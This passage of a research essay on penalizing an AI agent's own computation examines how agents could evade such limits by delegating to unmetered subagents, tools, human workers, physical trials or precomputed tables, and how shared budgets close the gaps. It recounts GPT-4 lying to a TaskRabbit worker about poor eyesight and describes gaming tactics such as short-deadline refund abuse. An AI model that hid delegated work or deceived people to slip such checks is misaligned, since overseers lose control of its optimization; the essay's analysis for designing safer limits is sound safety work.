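The experiment cannot show how much the measure itself contributed, because the team also trained on tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. The limit, the extra rewards and the choice of tasks all encouraged delegation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), which uses Kimi's reward as its main worked example, adds that the public material lacks the detail needed to reproduce it.

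Delegation did improve results. On BrowseComp, a test of hard questions that require searching the web, Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% with subagents and 60.6% without. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, it scored 79.0% with subagents and 72.7% without, and it reached a given score three to four and a half times faster with them.

The company's limits for BrowseComp show how little of the work the main agent has to do. According to Kimi's launch announcement, the main agent could take at most 15 steps, but each subagent could take up to 100, and the system can run up to 100 subagents. For the next version, K2.6, Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists maximums of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, with 15 steps for the main agent. At those maximums, a penalty on the main agent's steps alone would apply to fewer than one step in 250.

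Other developers reward speed in ways that leave parallel work uncharged or even pay for it. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) describes a model that hands parts of its thinking to workers and earns a reward for arranging them so that they can run at the same time, which the researchers calculate from the longest path through the job. *Parason* (2026) penalizes the number of tokens on the longest path and adds a reward based on the ratio

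η = 1 − L_latency / L_total

where L_latency is the number of tokens on the longest path and L_total the number of tokens in all. If the longest path has 4,000 tokens and the total is 8,000, η is 0.5. Adding 8,000 useless tokens in parallel branches raises it to 0.75. An agent that maximized this ratio alone would be paid for waste.

*ThreadWeaver* (2025) uses a similar ratio and discusses this risk. It caps the reward, gives it a small weight compared with the reward for correct answers, and limits each attempt to 40,000 tokens across all branches. It reports that this was enough to keep the model fast without harming its reasoning. Because the token limit is a simple form of shared budget, the result does not show what the model would have done with unlimited parallel work.

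Parallel branches can also produce better answers, which matters more for mild optimization than waste does. *Parason* distinguishes between splitting a problem into parts, which shortens the longest path, and making several attempts at the same problem, which improves accuracy by using more tokens to search more widely. A penalty on thinking is meant to discourage the second kind of branching. In the ticket machine, the best of ten tickets averages about 0.91. If ten subagents draw ten tickets each, the best of the hundred averages about 0.99. The longest path is ten tickets in both cases, so a penalty on the longest path is the same.

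In competitive programming tests reported in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model that repeatedly wrote, checked and revised a solution levelled off at an accuracy of about 0.55. Running 16 copies of this process in parallel, with 16 rounds each, and using the model's own checks to pick the best solution raised accuracy to about 0.61. This took 7.6 million tokens, or about 475,000 per copy if the copies were equally long. A penalty on the longest path would have counted only one copy, so the agent would have gained the extra accuracy for almost no extra penalty. The paper recommends running attempts in parallel to save time, not tokens.

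Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that its single agents typically used about four times as many total tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. The multi-agent systems therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agents. These figures are averages over Anthropic's own products, and people probably gave the multi-agent systems harder work, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of adding subagents.

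Running more subagents at once does not always finish a job faster. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared how well different models direct subagents. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, with slightly fewer, saved at least as much time. The paper attributes the difference to how well the main agent organizes the work, for example whether it avoids having subagents repeat one another. It did not investigate whether Kimi's training encouraged it to start too many, though a measure that does not penalize extra subagents would do little to discourage this.

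Users can also move work to where it isn't charged. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, had a limited allowance for Claude Fable, Anthropic's most expensive model at the time. He told his coding assistant to hand all coding to subagents running on less powerful models, and let it decide which ones to use. The assistant saved this as a standing instruction, noting that design and review should stay with the main model. Willison found that he got a lot done and that his Fable allowance shrank more slowly, but he did not report how many tokens the other models used. The case shows how easily work can be moved outside what a limit measures, but because Willison gave the instruction, it does not show that an agent would do this unprompted.

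The outcome can be better when the price of all the work counts. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) had agents of different sizes bid for jobs by submitting short plans, and picked the winner by expected value and price. This reduced the use of the largest agent by 52% and the total cost by 35%.

### Tools and services

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at needless length, and many training methods already discourage this by subtracting something from the reward for each token written. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys the variants. Some penalize long answers less heavily, so that the model can still reason through hard questions. Other penalties rise and fall with the model's accuracy during training. In practice, all of them are self-compute penalties, because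 they count the tokens the model itself writes.

Such a model can avoid the penalty if it has a tool. The simplest example is a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) compares two ways of computing a Fibonacci number, a term in the sequence where each number is the sum of the two before it. A model that works it out in words must write every step, so its token count grows at least in proportion to the number's position in the sequence, while a program to compute it takes the same few lines for any position. The interpreter's work still grows with the problem, but the model's token count doesn't include it.

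A model searching a network of connected points in words also has to write out every point it visits. If it uses code instead, it writes a short procedure once and the interpreter does the searching, so the search adds almost nothing to the penalty that was meant to limit it.

Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025) deliberately replaced thinking with tool use in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*. They trained small models to repair faulty Python code through a tool, reading the tool's new state after each command, instead of thinking in words about the repair. Models with as few as 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) learned to make good use of the extra computation. These models faced no penalty on thinking, but the result makes it more plausible that an agent under a penalty would find tools an adequate replacement for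 it.

Most experiments that penalize tool use leave the agent's own thinking unpenalized. They penalize tool calls because models trained only to get the right answer tend to make too many. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently* describes this as a shift from relying on the model's own reasoning to relying on external tools. The shift happens without any penalty on thinking, so adding one would strengthen a habit that ordinary training already produces.

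*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reported that penalizing tool calls reduced their number by up to 68.3%, while accuracy stayed about the same. *AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its model made 44.4% fewer calls than a model trained without the penalty, and its accuracy was 6.6 percentage points higher. *Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) presents a model that works with both images and text. The model was trained first to solve the tasks and then to rely more on itself, and it ended up making orders of magnitude fewer tool calls with higher accuracy.

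An agent that is charged for tool calls probably cuts back both by dropping wasteful calls, which moves no work elsewhere, and by doing more of the thinking itself. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents in training either think briefly and call tools often or think at length and call tools seldom. The agents that thought longer succeeded with over 70% of their calls and did better overall. Thinking and calling tools are at least partly interchangeable, so it is reasonable to expect a charge on one to increase the other.

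Penalizing tool use has drawbacks that a penalty on thinking could easily share. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help. *CARE-PO* (2026) lists further problems in earlier work, including search agents whose training collapsed and models that cut useful and useless calls alike. Researchers also disagree about the results. The AdaTIR paper reports better accuracy with its own method and a 14.2% drop with Wang's method in one comparison. But AdaTIR's model was allowed one tool call per problem, while the figures for Wang's method came from a set-up that allowed three.

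Few studies combine the two lines of research. *CARE-PO* notes that researchers have thoroughly studied how to control a model's reasoning tokens, but have studied how to control its tool calls much less. Some models let the user choose how much they reason, but this setting usually doesn't affect tool calls, so a model on its lowest setting can still start a long computation elsewhere.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, explain why the length of a model's output stops being a guide to the whole job once it uses tools. When a model only writes, the total time is the sum of the time it spends generating text at each step, so a limit on tokens is also a limit on time. With tools, the total becomes

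t_all = Σ t_gen + Σ t_tool

where t_gen is the time the model spends writing at each step and t_tool the time the tool takes to respond. If a tool takes m times as long as the model, the step lasts (m + 1) times as long as the writing. With m = 25, for instance, the model's own writing makes up less than 4% of the time. Since m varies from step to step and the model cannot know it in advance, a short piece of reasoning can belong to a long job, and a long one to a short job.

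This argument comes from the equations, but Ma and colleagues also show that tool delays matter in practice. They had six models of different sizes play text adventure games under a time limit, with and without an artificial delay on every move. Without the delay, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion in the game Detective when the limit was between 50 and 120 seconds, because it could make more moves. With a delay of about 50 seconds per move, the largest model did best in all four games.

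Elapsed time also doesn't measure how much thinking an agent delegates. In the games, the added seconds are spent waiting, and nothing is computed. But Ma and colleagues also include tasks in which the agent writes a program to train a machine-learning model, for example to identify plants from their leaves. Running the program takes most of the time in these tasks. The agent writes about a page of code, and the search for a model that fits the data happens entirely in the tool. A penalty on the agent's tokens would miss nearly all of the optimization in such a task.

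### People

Agents have also got people to do things for them. In the best-known case, in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker supplied the answer. OpenAI described the episode in its technical report on GPT-4.

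Hiring has become easier since the TaskRabbit case. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is designed for AI agents to book people for jobs in the physical world. Those jobs are mostly physical labor, which a charge on computation would not cover anyway. The TaskRabbit case is closer to delegated computation, because the worker looked at a picture and worked out what it showed, with only a few messages of instruction.

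GPT-4 was not charged for its own computation, and no one has reported that the agents on RentAHuman were. GPT-4 asked for help because it could not do the task itself, not to save effort. These cases show that agents can get useful work from people, but they are not evidence that a penalty would lead them to do so. People also cost money and take minutes or hours to answer, so an agent with a choice of helpers would usually have a cheaper and faster one for anything a program can do.

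### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested the loophole directly by penalizing an agent's own thinking, giving it an unpenalized helper and recording where the work goes. The nearest evidence comes from penalties on the longest path and penalties on tool calls. Developers who penalized the longest path wanted their agents to delegate and rewarded them for it. Penalties on tool calls pushed agents towards their own thinking.

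A direct test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could train four copies of the same language-model agent on the same tasks, penalizing two of them for each token they write. One penalized agent and one unpenalized agent would be able to start a subagent. The subagent should run the same model as the agent, so that its answers are about as good, and the researchers should count its tokens without penalizing the agent for them.

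If the agent delegates to avoid the charge, the charged agent with a subagent should write fewer tokens of its own than the uncharged agent with a subagent, and its subagent should write more than the other's. A fall in the agent's own tokens would not be enough evidence, because the charge might only have made it more concise. A fifth agent, charged for its subagent's tokens as well as its own, would help show why agents delegate. If it delegated as much as the agent charged only for its own tokens, it would probably be doing so because subagents are useful, for instance because they start with a clean working memory.

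Researchers should also vary the charge, to test the prediction from the ticket machine that agents delegate when the charge is low and think for themselves when it is high, except on tasks with a single right answer. They could test Kinniment's idea that a mild agent may never discover delegation by listing the subagent among the tools for some agents and letting others find out for themselves that they can start one.

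During training, the charge should start near zero and rise slowly, because strong penalties early on can make a model stop using tools altogether. Orenstein and colleagues also suggest this as a way to train their agents with less experience. Just telling an agent about the charge would probably not be enough. When Ma and colleagues gave models three-quarters of their usual time for competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.1 finished a third of them within the limit and Qwen3-8B finished 30%.

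The choice of tasks matters most. Counting tokens would show whether the agent moves work to a subagent, but not whether it stops being mild. To test that, the researchers would need tasks with a clearly good-enough result and a range of more extreme results beyond it. They could then see whether an agent with an unpenalized subagent goes past the point where the penalty would otherwise have stopped it.

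## When a physical process counts as delegated thinking

Researchers who penalize an agent for delegating to a subagent can count the subagent's tokens. But when a gardener pours out a bucket of water to see how her yard drains, there are no tokens to count. A designer who wants a penalty to cover cases like this first has to define when a physical process counts as computation done for the agent.

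### Does a rock compute?

*Physical Computing* (2022) describes the simplest definition, the "simple mapping account", in which a physical system performs a computation if its states, and the transitions between them, mirror those of the computation.

Matches of this kind are easy to find. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object matches every computation that takes no input and steps through a finite set of states. Suppose a computation passes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock in the sun is in a slightly different physical condition at each of four moments. If we label its first and third conditions "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock matches the computation. The same method works for longer sequences.

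David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that such labels record only what the rock happened to do. A calculator that shows 5 when someone types 2 + 3 would have shown 6 for 2 + 4, and nothing similar is true of the rock. Chalmers found that requiring the right response to inputs that were never given was still too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet that condition. He therefore also required the parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the physical system.

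His conditions stop the rock from computing everything, but he accepted that every system computes something. His definition is therefore too broad for a penalty, because most of the penalty would come from processes like weather, rivers and digestion that have nothing to do with the agent's task.

### Encoding a question and decoding an answer

In *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), Horsman, Stepney and colleagues add a user to the definition. The user encodes a problem in the state of a physical system. The system then changes according to physical laws, and the user decodes its final state as the answer. To add the binary numbers 01 and 10, for example, a computer represents each 1 as a high voltage and each 0 as a low one. Its circuits change the voltages, and the user reads the result as 11. If nobody encodes or decodes anything, the system is not computing, even if it goes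 through the same physical changes.

The user also needs a well-tested theory of the device, so that she can trust an answer she has not worked out in another way. This rules out Putnam's labels for the states of a rock, because whoever chooses the labels must already know what the computation does and so learns nothing new from the rock.

A computer's user need not be human. Horsman and colleagues give the example of an AI that solves a problem with a calculator. People can also be part of the computer. Scientists have built online games whose players help optimize circuits for quantum computers, and the players need not know what problem they are solving. Horsman and colleagues note that an AI could use such a game. If the AI were under a self-compute penalty, the players would be helping it without knowing.

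On this criterion, a process is delegated computation if the agent encodes a question in it and decodes an answer that it uses instead of thinking. Horsman and colleagues regard whether this happens as an objective fact, which an observer could establish by watching a student use a calculator. But applying a penalty would require checking this automatically for every process the agent can affect, and observers can miss an encoding. For example, scientists accepted only in the 1960s, after much debate, that the bee's "waggle dance" carries information. An agent that scores higher when its delegation goes unnoticed would also have a reason to use encodings that nobody recognizes.

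### Circuits, soap films and Tetris

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve oscillators, which are circuits whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. An evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors in different ways, repeatedly testing a batch of designs and recombining the best. The target frequency was 25 kHz (25,000 cycles per second). Designs that oscillate are very unlikely to arise by chance, so the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

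Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they amplified radio signals from nearby computers and those signals stayed steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of measurement. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

The circuit picked up a ready-made signal from the computers. They were not computing for it, because nothing encoded a question in them. Still, the case shows that a search can exploit things its designers never thought of as available. This also happens outside evolutionary algorithms. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including systems that broke the intended limits of their training environments.

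The way the algorithm tested its designs is closer to delegation. For each design, a computer set the switches that connected the transistors, which took less than a millisecond, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle and then measured the output. Measuring the physical circuit took the place of simulating it, and worked better. When the researchers simulated the successful oscillators, including the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated circuits failed to oscillate.

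Soap films come nearer to computing an answer. Suppose someone wants the shortest network of lines connecting a set of points, with extra junctions allowed. No known method solves every large case of this problem quickly. But if she puts a peg at each point between two glass plates, dips the plates in soapy water and lifts them out, a film forms between the pegs and pulls itself into a short network. In *P=NP*, Bringsjord and Taylor argued from this that a class of hard problems must have fast solutions.

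In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson describes testing soap films at home with glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap. The film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, but did so less reliably with five to seven. Dipping the same pegs twice could give different networks, and some failed to connect every peg. Aaronson compares the film to a rock stuck in a mountain crevice, which would have to roll uphill before it could reach a lower place.

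An agent could still get a rough answer from a soap film, using only the computation needed to place the pegs and look at the result. The film is unreliable, so it is a poor computer by Horsman and colleagues' standard, which requires confidence in the device. But an agent that maximizes its expected score will use an unreliable device if the answer is good enough on average, so a penalty that covered only well-understood devices would miss some useful ones.

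People use physical actions to do some of their thinking even when no one penalizes them for thinking. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied players of Tetris, a video game in which the player turns falling shapes and fits them together. Players rotated the shapes more often than was needed to place them. Kirsh and Maglio call such a rotation an epistemic action, a physical action whose main purpose is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable.

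Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the timings in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Rotating a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to choose the button. Rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. At the game's top speed, a shape falls one square every 100 milliseconds, so it drops about three squares during an on-screen rotation and ten during a mental one, on a screen 30 squares high.

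Maglio and Kirsh found in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* that players undo a larger share of their moves as they improve, so the extra moves are not just beginners' mistakes. Some of the extra rotations may help players recognize a shape instead of replacing mental rotation, so the timings don't prove that every one saves a second of thought.

### Which processes count

A wind tunnel clearly meets the criterion. An engineer puts a scale model of a wing in the tunnel, measures the forces on it and scales them up to predict the forces on the real wing. Otherwise she would have had to calculate the airflow. It is hard to decide how large the penalty should be, because air does not perform countable steps. A designer could base the penalty on the tunnel's energy use instead, but that has its own problems.

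Arbital gives the example of a thermostat, which forces one part of the world to a particular temperature. It warns that if devices like this don't count as extra optimization, an agent could add many other kinds of optimization without building a full subagent.

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, argue that thermostats contain computation. In an older type, a two-metal coil moves as the room cools until it touches a contact, which switches on the heater. The position of the coil represents the temperature, and the contact compares it with the setting. The computation's user is the heating system, which stands in for the engineer who designed it.

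The philosopher Tim van Gelder disagrees about a similar device, the governor that regulates a steam engine with a pair of spinning balls. He accepts that the angle of the governor's arms is closely related to the engine's speed, but denies that it represents the speed. He suggests asking whether describing the device in terms of representation helps to explain it. Horsman and colleagues accept this test and think the governor passes, because representation explains why its builders linked the parts as they did.

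Designers can penalize an agent's thinking without settling this dispute. An agent that checked a thermometer every minute would make 1,440 decisions a day, and a thermostat saves it from making them. The thermostat therefore does delegated work, but it only repeats one simple comparison and never searches for a better plan. A sensible penalty could count this work but add almost nothing for it.

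A boulder rolling down a hill does not compute anything for anyone if the agent only wants it at the bottom. If the agent releases it to find out which way a landslide would go, and reads the answer from its path, the boulder replaces a calculation. Its motion may be identical in both cases, so a meter attached to the boulder could not tell them apart. (Whether a boulder could also be a subagent is a separate dispute.)

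Selective breeding is harder to classify. Suppose a breeder crosses wheat plants, sows the seed in dry soil and keeps the plants that survive. She searches through thousands of combinations of genes without working out what any of them does. For Horsman and colleagues, a computation ends in an abstract answer, such as a number. On a strict reading, then, the breeding programme is a computation only if she decodes an answer by reading the survivors' genes to learn which ones help. If she only wants the seed, the result is a physical product.

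The search is equally large in both cases, however, and the penalty exists to limit search, so it would make more sense for a designer to count both. A more general test would be whether the process selects among options for the agent, even if it never reports an answer. That test is vaguer, because markets, ecosystems and competitions select among options too, and an agent that buys bread relies on the results of that selection.

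The last hard case is a table of results computed years ago. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses the example of chess endgame tables, which list the outcomes of positions with few pieces left. A chess program that looks up a position encodes a question and decodes an answer, but the lookup takes very little work. Most of the work went into building the table, and whether to count it depends on the system boundary. Sunehag calls saved results that reduce later work "work-reducing information" and notes that much of it comes from work done in advance, such as training a language model.

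Penalizing the agent for all of this past work would be impractical. The penalty would cover every book it read and its own training, though it cannot change how much computation went into either. But ignoring past work altogether would let an agent that keeps files between tasks build a large table while its computation is unpenalized and consult it once the penalty applies. The designer can close this loophole by applying a penalty for the table when the agent builds it or has a helper build it.

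### Trying things out instead of simulating them

An engineer can find out whether a bridge will stand by modelling it or by building it. Under the 2013 criterion, only the model is a computation. The real bridge does not represent a bridge, so building it is a trial. The breeder who only wants the seed, the algorithm that tested real circuits and the Tetris player who turns the shape on the screen are also running trials.

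A trial can therefore replace thinking without being a computation. Even if a designer extended the penalty to every computer in the world, an agent that ran trials would be penalized only for the little thinking it takes to set up a trial and read the outcome.

This matters for safety because trying a plan in the real world can hurt people in ways that simulating it can't. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an agent is choosing a timing plan for a town's traffic lights and can examine plans one at a time. Each plan has a value between 0 and 1, depending on how much it shortens the average journey. One plan in 20 also holds up ambulances, which isn't part of the agent's objective. The penalty is 0.00001 per unit of computation. Simulating a plan takes 2,000 units, while running it on the streets for a day and reading the traffic counts takes 50.

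| | Simulates plans | Tries plans on the streets |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per plan | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Agent's average score | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Plans examined, on average | 5 | 32 |
| Plans that run on the streets | 1 | 32 |
| Of these, plans that hold up ambulances, on average | 0.05 | 1.6 |

The agent that simulates examines five plans and puts one on the streets. The agent that runs trials puts 32 plans on the streets and scores higher. It searches more than six times as many plans, so the penalty hardly makes it mild. Doubling the penalty would reduce the number of trials to about 22, but it would also widen the gap between the two scores from 0.17 to 0.24, giving the agent more reason to run trials. With no penalty, the agent would have no reason in this example to prefer street trials to simulation.

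Other drawbacks, such as the time required, may discourage trials, as they may discourage any delegation. Thirty-two trials take more than a month, so an agent that has to finish in a week would simulate most of its plans. Trials can also be the better choice, as with the oscillators, so banning them would sometimes leave an agent relying on a simulation that gives the wrong answer.

The designer could instead add a penalty for harm. In this example, with a penalty of 0.39 for each trial that delays an ambulance, the agent would lose as much from a trial, on average, as from a simulation. But the designer has to think of ambulances beforehand, and the agent has to know roughly how often its plans delay them. Estimating that without a trial takes computation, which the agent is penalized for.

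## Passing the limit on to the helpers an agent creates

Most of an AI agent's helpers are programs that it starts itself. A designer can try to make the limit on the agent apply to those programs too, by restricting how much they compute or how they make decisions.

### Counting the descendants

A subagent may start subagents of its own, so the count has to include all of an agent's descendants, not only the helpers it starts directly. If C_d is the computation that descendant d performs, the agent maximizes

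V − λ(C_A + Σ_d C_d)

Charging for the helper's tickets reverses the result in the ticket machine. There the player pays c for each ticket, and instructing a helper takes as much thought as m tickets. If the helper's tickets also cost c, the helper can do no better than the player, who scores 1 − √(2c) on average. Delegating therefore scores 1 − √(2c) − mc, which is lower whenever c is above zero. With c = 0.005 and m = 10, the player scores 0.90 alone and 0.85 with the helper. Delegating scored 0.95 when the helper's tickets were free.

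The wider count also gives the agent a reason to restrain its helpers. Under a self-compute penalty, the player does not care how many tickets the helper buys. Once those tickets lower her own score, she does best to tell the helper to stop where she would stop herself.

Delegating can still be the better choice when the helper is much more efficient. In the same example, a helper that needs a quarter of the computation per ticket would break even, and one that needs even less would be worth instructing.

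### Limits that a program can multiply

Operating systems had this problem long before AI agents did. Unix-like systems let an administrator limit the processor time of a process, which is a single running program. Each child process it starts inherits the limit, but the child's count of time used starts at zero, so the limit doesn't cap the total. A process limited to 60 seconds can start ten children that together use 600 seconds, and those children can start children of their own.

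Linux deals with this through control groups. *The New Control Group Interfaces*, by the developers of systemd, describes them as labelled groups of processes whose resource use the system monitors and controls together. Systemd is the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines. In *Control CPU, memory, and tasks*, a lesson for software developers, Copes explains that systemd puts each service in its own group. A limit on the service then covers its whole tree of processes, so the service cannot avoid the limit by starting more processes. If the limit is half of one processor and ten processes are busy, each gets about a twentieth of a processor.

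That limit caps a rate, but a penalty on computation needs a running total. Linux also keeps one for each group, so a designer could calculate the penalty by multiplying the group's total processor time by λ.

Administrators can also cap the number of processes in a group. SUSE, a Linux company, recommends this to protect against "fork bombs", programs that start new processes until the machine has no room for more. The cap does little for mild optimization, though, since a few processes can compute for a very long time.

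### One budget for a family of subagents

Software for AI agents has gone through the same change. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can start several layers of subagents from a single command. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex's older token budget applied separately to each turn of each agent, and that nothing counted the tokens used by the whole tree of agents. Dozens of agents could work at once, each with a full allowance.

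A second post by Vaughan, *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), cites a public bug report in which Codex logged 632 session loops within one second, created 248 sessions over two days, and used up a weekly allowance 20 to 50 times faster than a single agent would have. All agents in a session share the newer budget, which counts weighted tokens. A designer could use such weights to make a token from a large model count for more than a token from a small one.

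Docker's *Budget*, a page on limiting the agents that its software runs, explains why agents must share one budget. If each agent had its own allowance, a run could spend N times the limit by starting N subagents. In the page's example, two agents share a budget called "shell-work" and together can spend at most 3 cents.

Docker's time limit follows the same principle. It adds up the time all the agents spend working, so ten agents working in parallel for a minute use ten minutes. The Kimi team's critical steps would count only the slowest agent.

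In the earlier example of looking up ten companies, the task took 121,000 tokens when the main agent worked alone, 162,000 with ten subagents and 322,000 with twenty. Suppose the penalty is one millionth per token. If it covers only the main agent's two steps, it is 0.002 with either ten or twenty subagents. If it covers the whole tree, it is 0.121 for the main agent alone, 0.162 with ten subagents and 0.322 with twenty. Under the whole-tree penalty, the agent would start the first ten subagents only if they raised the value of the result by more than 0.041, and the second ten only if they raised it by more than another 0.16.

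Other settings limit the shape of the tree instead of its total. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex by default allows six open agent threads at a time, and the main agent can start subagents, but those subagents can't start more. These settings don't cap the total, because another thread can open when one closes.

### Dividing a budget in advance

A common ledger needs every agent to report to it as it works. Alternatively, each agent can divide its own budget among the helpers it starts. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose contracts that keep the helpers' combined limits within the limit of the agent that started them.

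*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states the condition as a formula. Write c_A for what agent A spends itself, B_A for its budget and B_i for the budget of its i-th helper. Then

c_A + Σᵢ B_i ≤ B_A

has to hold for every agent that has helpers. Suppose the main agent has 100,000 tokens, uses 10,000 and gives three subagents 30,000 each. One of them uses 6,000 and gives two helpers 12,000 each. The condition holds at both levels, with nothing to spare, so a fourth subagent would have to take its tokens from the other three.

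The paper proves that the whole tree then stays within the main agent's budget. An agent without helpers stays within its own budget because the software stops it there. An agent with helpers uses c_A itself, and each helper's branch uses at most that helper's budget, so by the condition the sum is at most B_A. Repeating this step up the tree extends the result to the main agent. Retries do not break the result, since they draw on the same budget. The software can check the condition in one pass through the plan, before it calls any model.

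Most failures here are ordinary programming errors. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents built on language models overran their budgets. Its remedy is to represent the budget as an object that the programming language Rust does not let a program copy, or use again after giving it away, so a program that tried to spend the same budget twice would fail to compile.

Helpers can overspend a correctly divided budget when one of them misses its deadline. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes this kind of double spend. A coordinator with two units of budget gives one each to workers A and B. Worker A does not answer in time, so the coordinator takes back A's unit and gives it to worker C. But A was only slow and still finishes, so the workers use three units instead of two, although every allocation was within the rules.

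The same paper points out that delegation does not always form a tree, because a helper may work for several agents at once. If each agent's penalty covers all its descendants, the penalties count that helper's work more than once. A single ledger for the whole group counts it once, but someone must then decide which agent's score the work lowers.

Budget software mostly guards against accidents, but a designer of penalties has to expect the agent to look for gaps, because exploiting them raises its score. For example, if the ledger refunds the budget of a helper that times out, an agent could set very short deadlines and still read the late answers.

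### How much work a team uses

Whether a ledger covers a piece of work depends on where the designer draws the system boundary, and Sunehag shows how much this can matter for a single model. Many AI products run a language model inside a controller, a program that writes the prompt, asks for a draft, tests it and decides whether to try again. If the boundary includes the whole workflow, the ledger covers the prompts, all the drafts and the tests. If it includes only the model, the controller's work isn't counted, and the prompt it writes counts as information supplied from outside.

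Suppose the controller asks for 20 drafts of 1,000 tokens each and returns the last. The answer took 1,000 tokens if the boundary is drawn around a single run of the model, but 20,000 tokens plus the testing if it is drawn around the workflow. Sunehag keeps the boundary fixed within each comparison, which is enough to measure a system fairly but not enough for a penalty. If the agent can start computation outside a fixed boundary, it can move work there.

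When the boundary does surround a whole team, the team may use more computation than one system with the same resources. In Sunehag's example, two components each receive one bit, and the team has to report whether the bits differ. A single process that sees both bits needs five operations. Two components need 13 if one is assigned to send its bit and the other to compare and report, and 18 without fixed roles, because both then send and both report.

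Agreeing on roles also takes work. In the example, the components can establish their roles on the first task in which their bits differ. This takes three extra operations and saves five on every later task. The team never gets down to five operations, however long it works together.

Sunehag does not claim this holds for every team. The single system gives a lower bound only if, for each successful run of the team, it has a run that reaches the same target with no more work. The single system may also be impossible to build, for instance because privacy rules keep the two bits apart. The task then requires a team, and the extra work is unavoidable.

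Some evidence suggests that larger teams of AI agents also use more tokens to get the same result. Sunehag reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord of curves that OpenAI published for swarms of one, four and sixteen agents. Ord estimates from these curves that, on a benchmark called SEC-Bench Pro, a swarm of four used roughly twice as many tokens as a single agent to get the same score, and a swarm of sixteen used roughly twice as many as the swarm of four. These estimates cover only one company's agents.

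If the pattern is general, a penalty that counts every descendant will usually make an agent do its own work, except where a helper is more efficient or has something the agent lacks. That suits a designer who wants mildness, but is much less suitable for a company whose customers want answers quickly, because sixteen agents working in parallel may finish sooner than one.

### Where the meter stops

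A ledger for subagents counts tokens, but much of the work an agent delegates does not consist of tokens. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a budget that gives its model Claude a running countdown during a task, covering Claude's thinking, its tool calls and the results it reads. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude runs a command that checks a software project for known security flaws. The command's 2,800 tokens of output count against the budget, but the computation that produced them does not.

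A subagent's work could also go mostly uncounted. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes subagents in Claude Code, its coding assistant, that work through files in their own memory and return only a summary. Anthropic does not offer task budgets in Claude Code, and the budgets are advisory anyway. But if a developer ran a subagent as a tool under this counting rule, the budget would shrink only by the length of the summary, however much the subagent had read.

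Docker's cost limit misses some helpers because a model without a listed price, such as one that runs on the user's own computer, adds nothing to the total. Docker warns the user when this happens and lets developers enter the missing price by hand. It also checks its limits only between turns, so a run can exceed them by as much as one turn uses.

Even control groups fail to count some work. A 2015 message on the Linux kernel mailing list listed work that the kernel, the core of the operating system, does for processes but cannot easily attribute to them, such as updating timers, scheduling, and setting up new processes before they run. According to the message, fork bombs exploit this uncounted work. It proposed limiting each such resource at its source.

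Ethereum has one of the most complete meters for computation in use. It is a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together, and it stores programs called contracts. The sender of a transaction pays for every step a contract takes, in units called gas. When one contract calls another, the second uses gas from the same transaction, and the caller can pass on at most 63/64 of what it has left, so a contract cannot increase its allowance by calling others.

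Someone can still keep a long computation off the meter by running it on an ordinary computer and sending the contract a short proof that the result is correct. Checking the proof takes far fewer steps than running the computation. One multiplication on Ethereum uses 5 gas, so the billion multiplications in the earlier matrix example would use 5 billion. At the gas rates that took effect in a 2019 upgrade, the main step in checking a Groth16 proof, a widely used type, uses 181,000 gas whatever the size of the computation, which is less than 1/20,000 of the gas for the multiplications.

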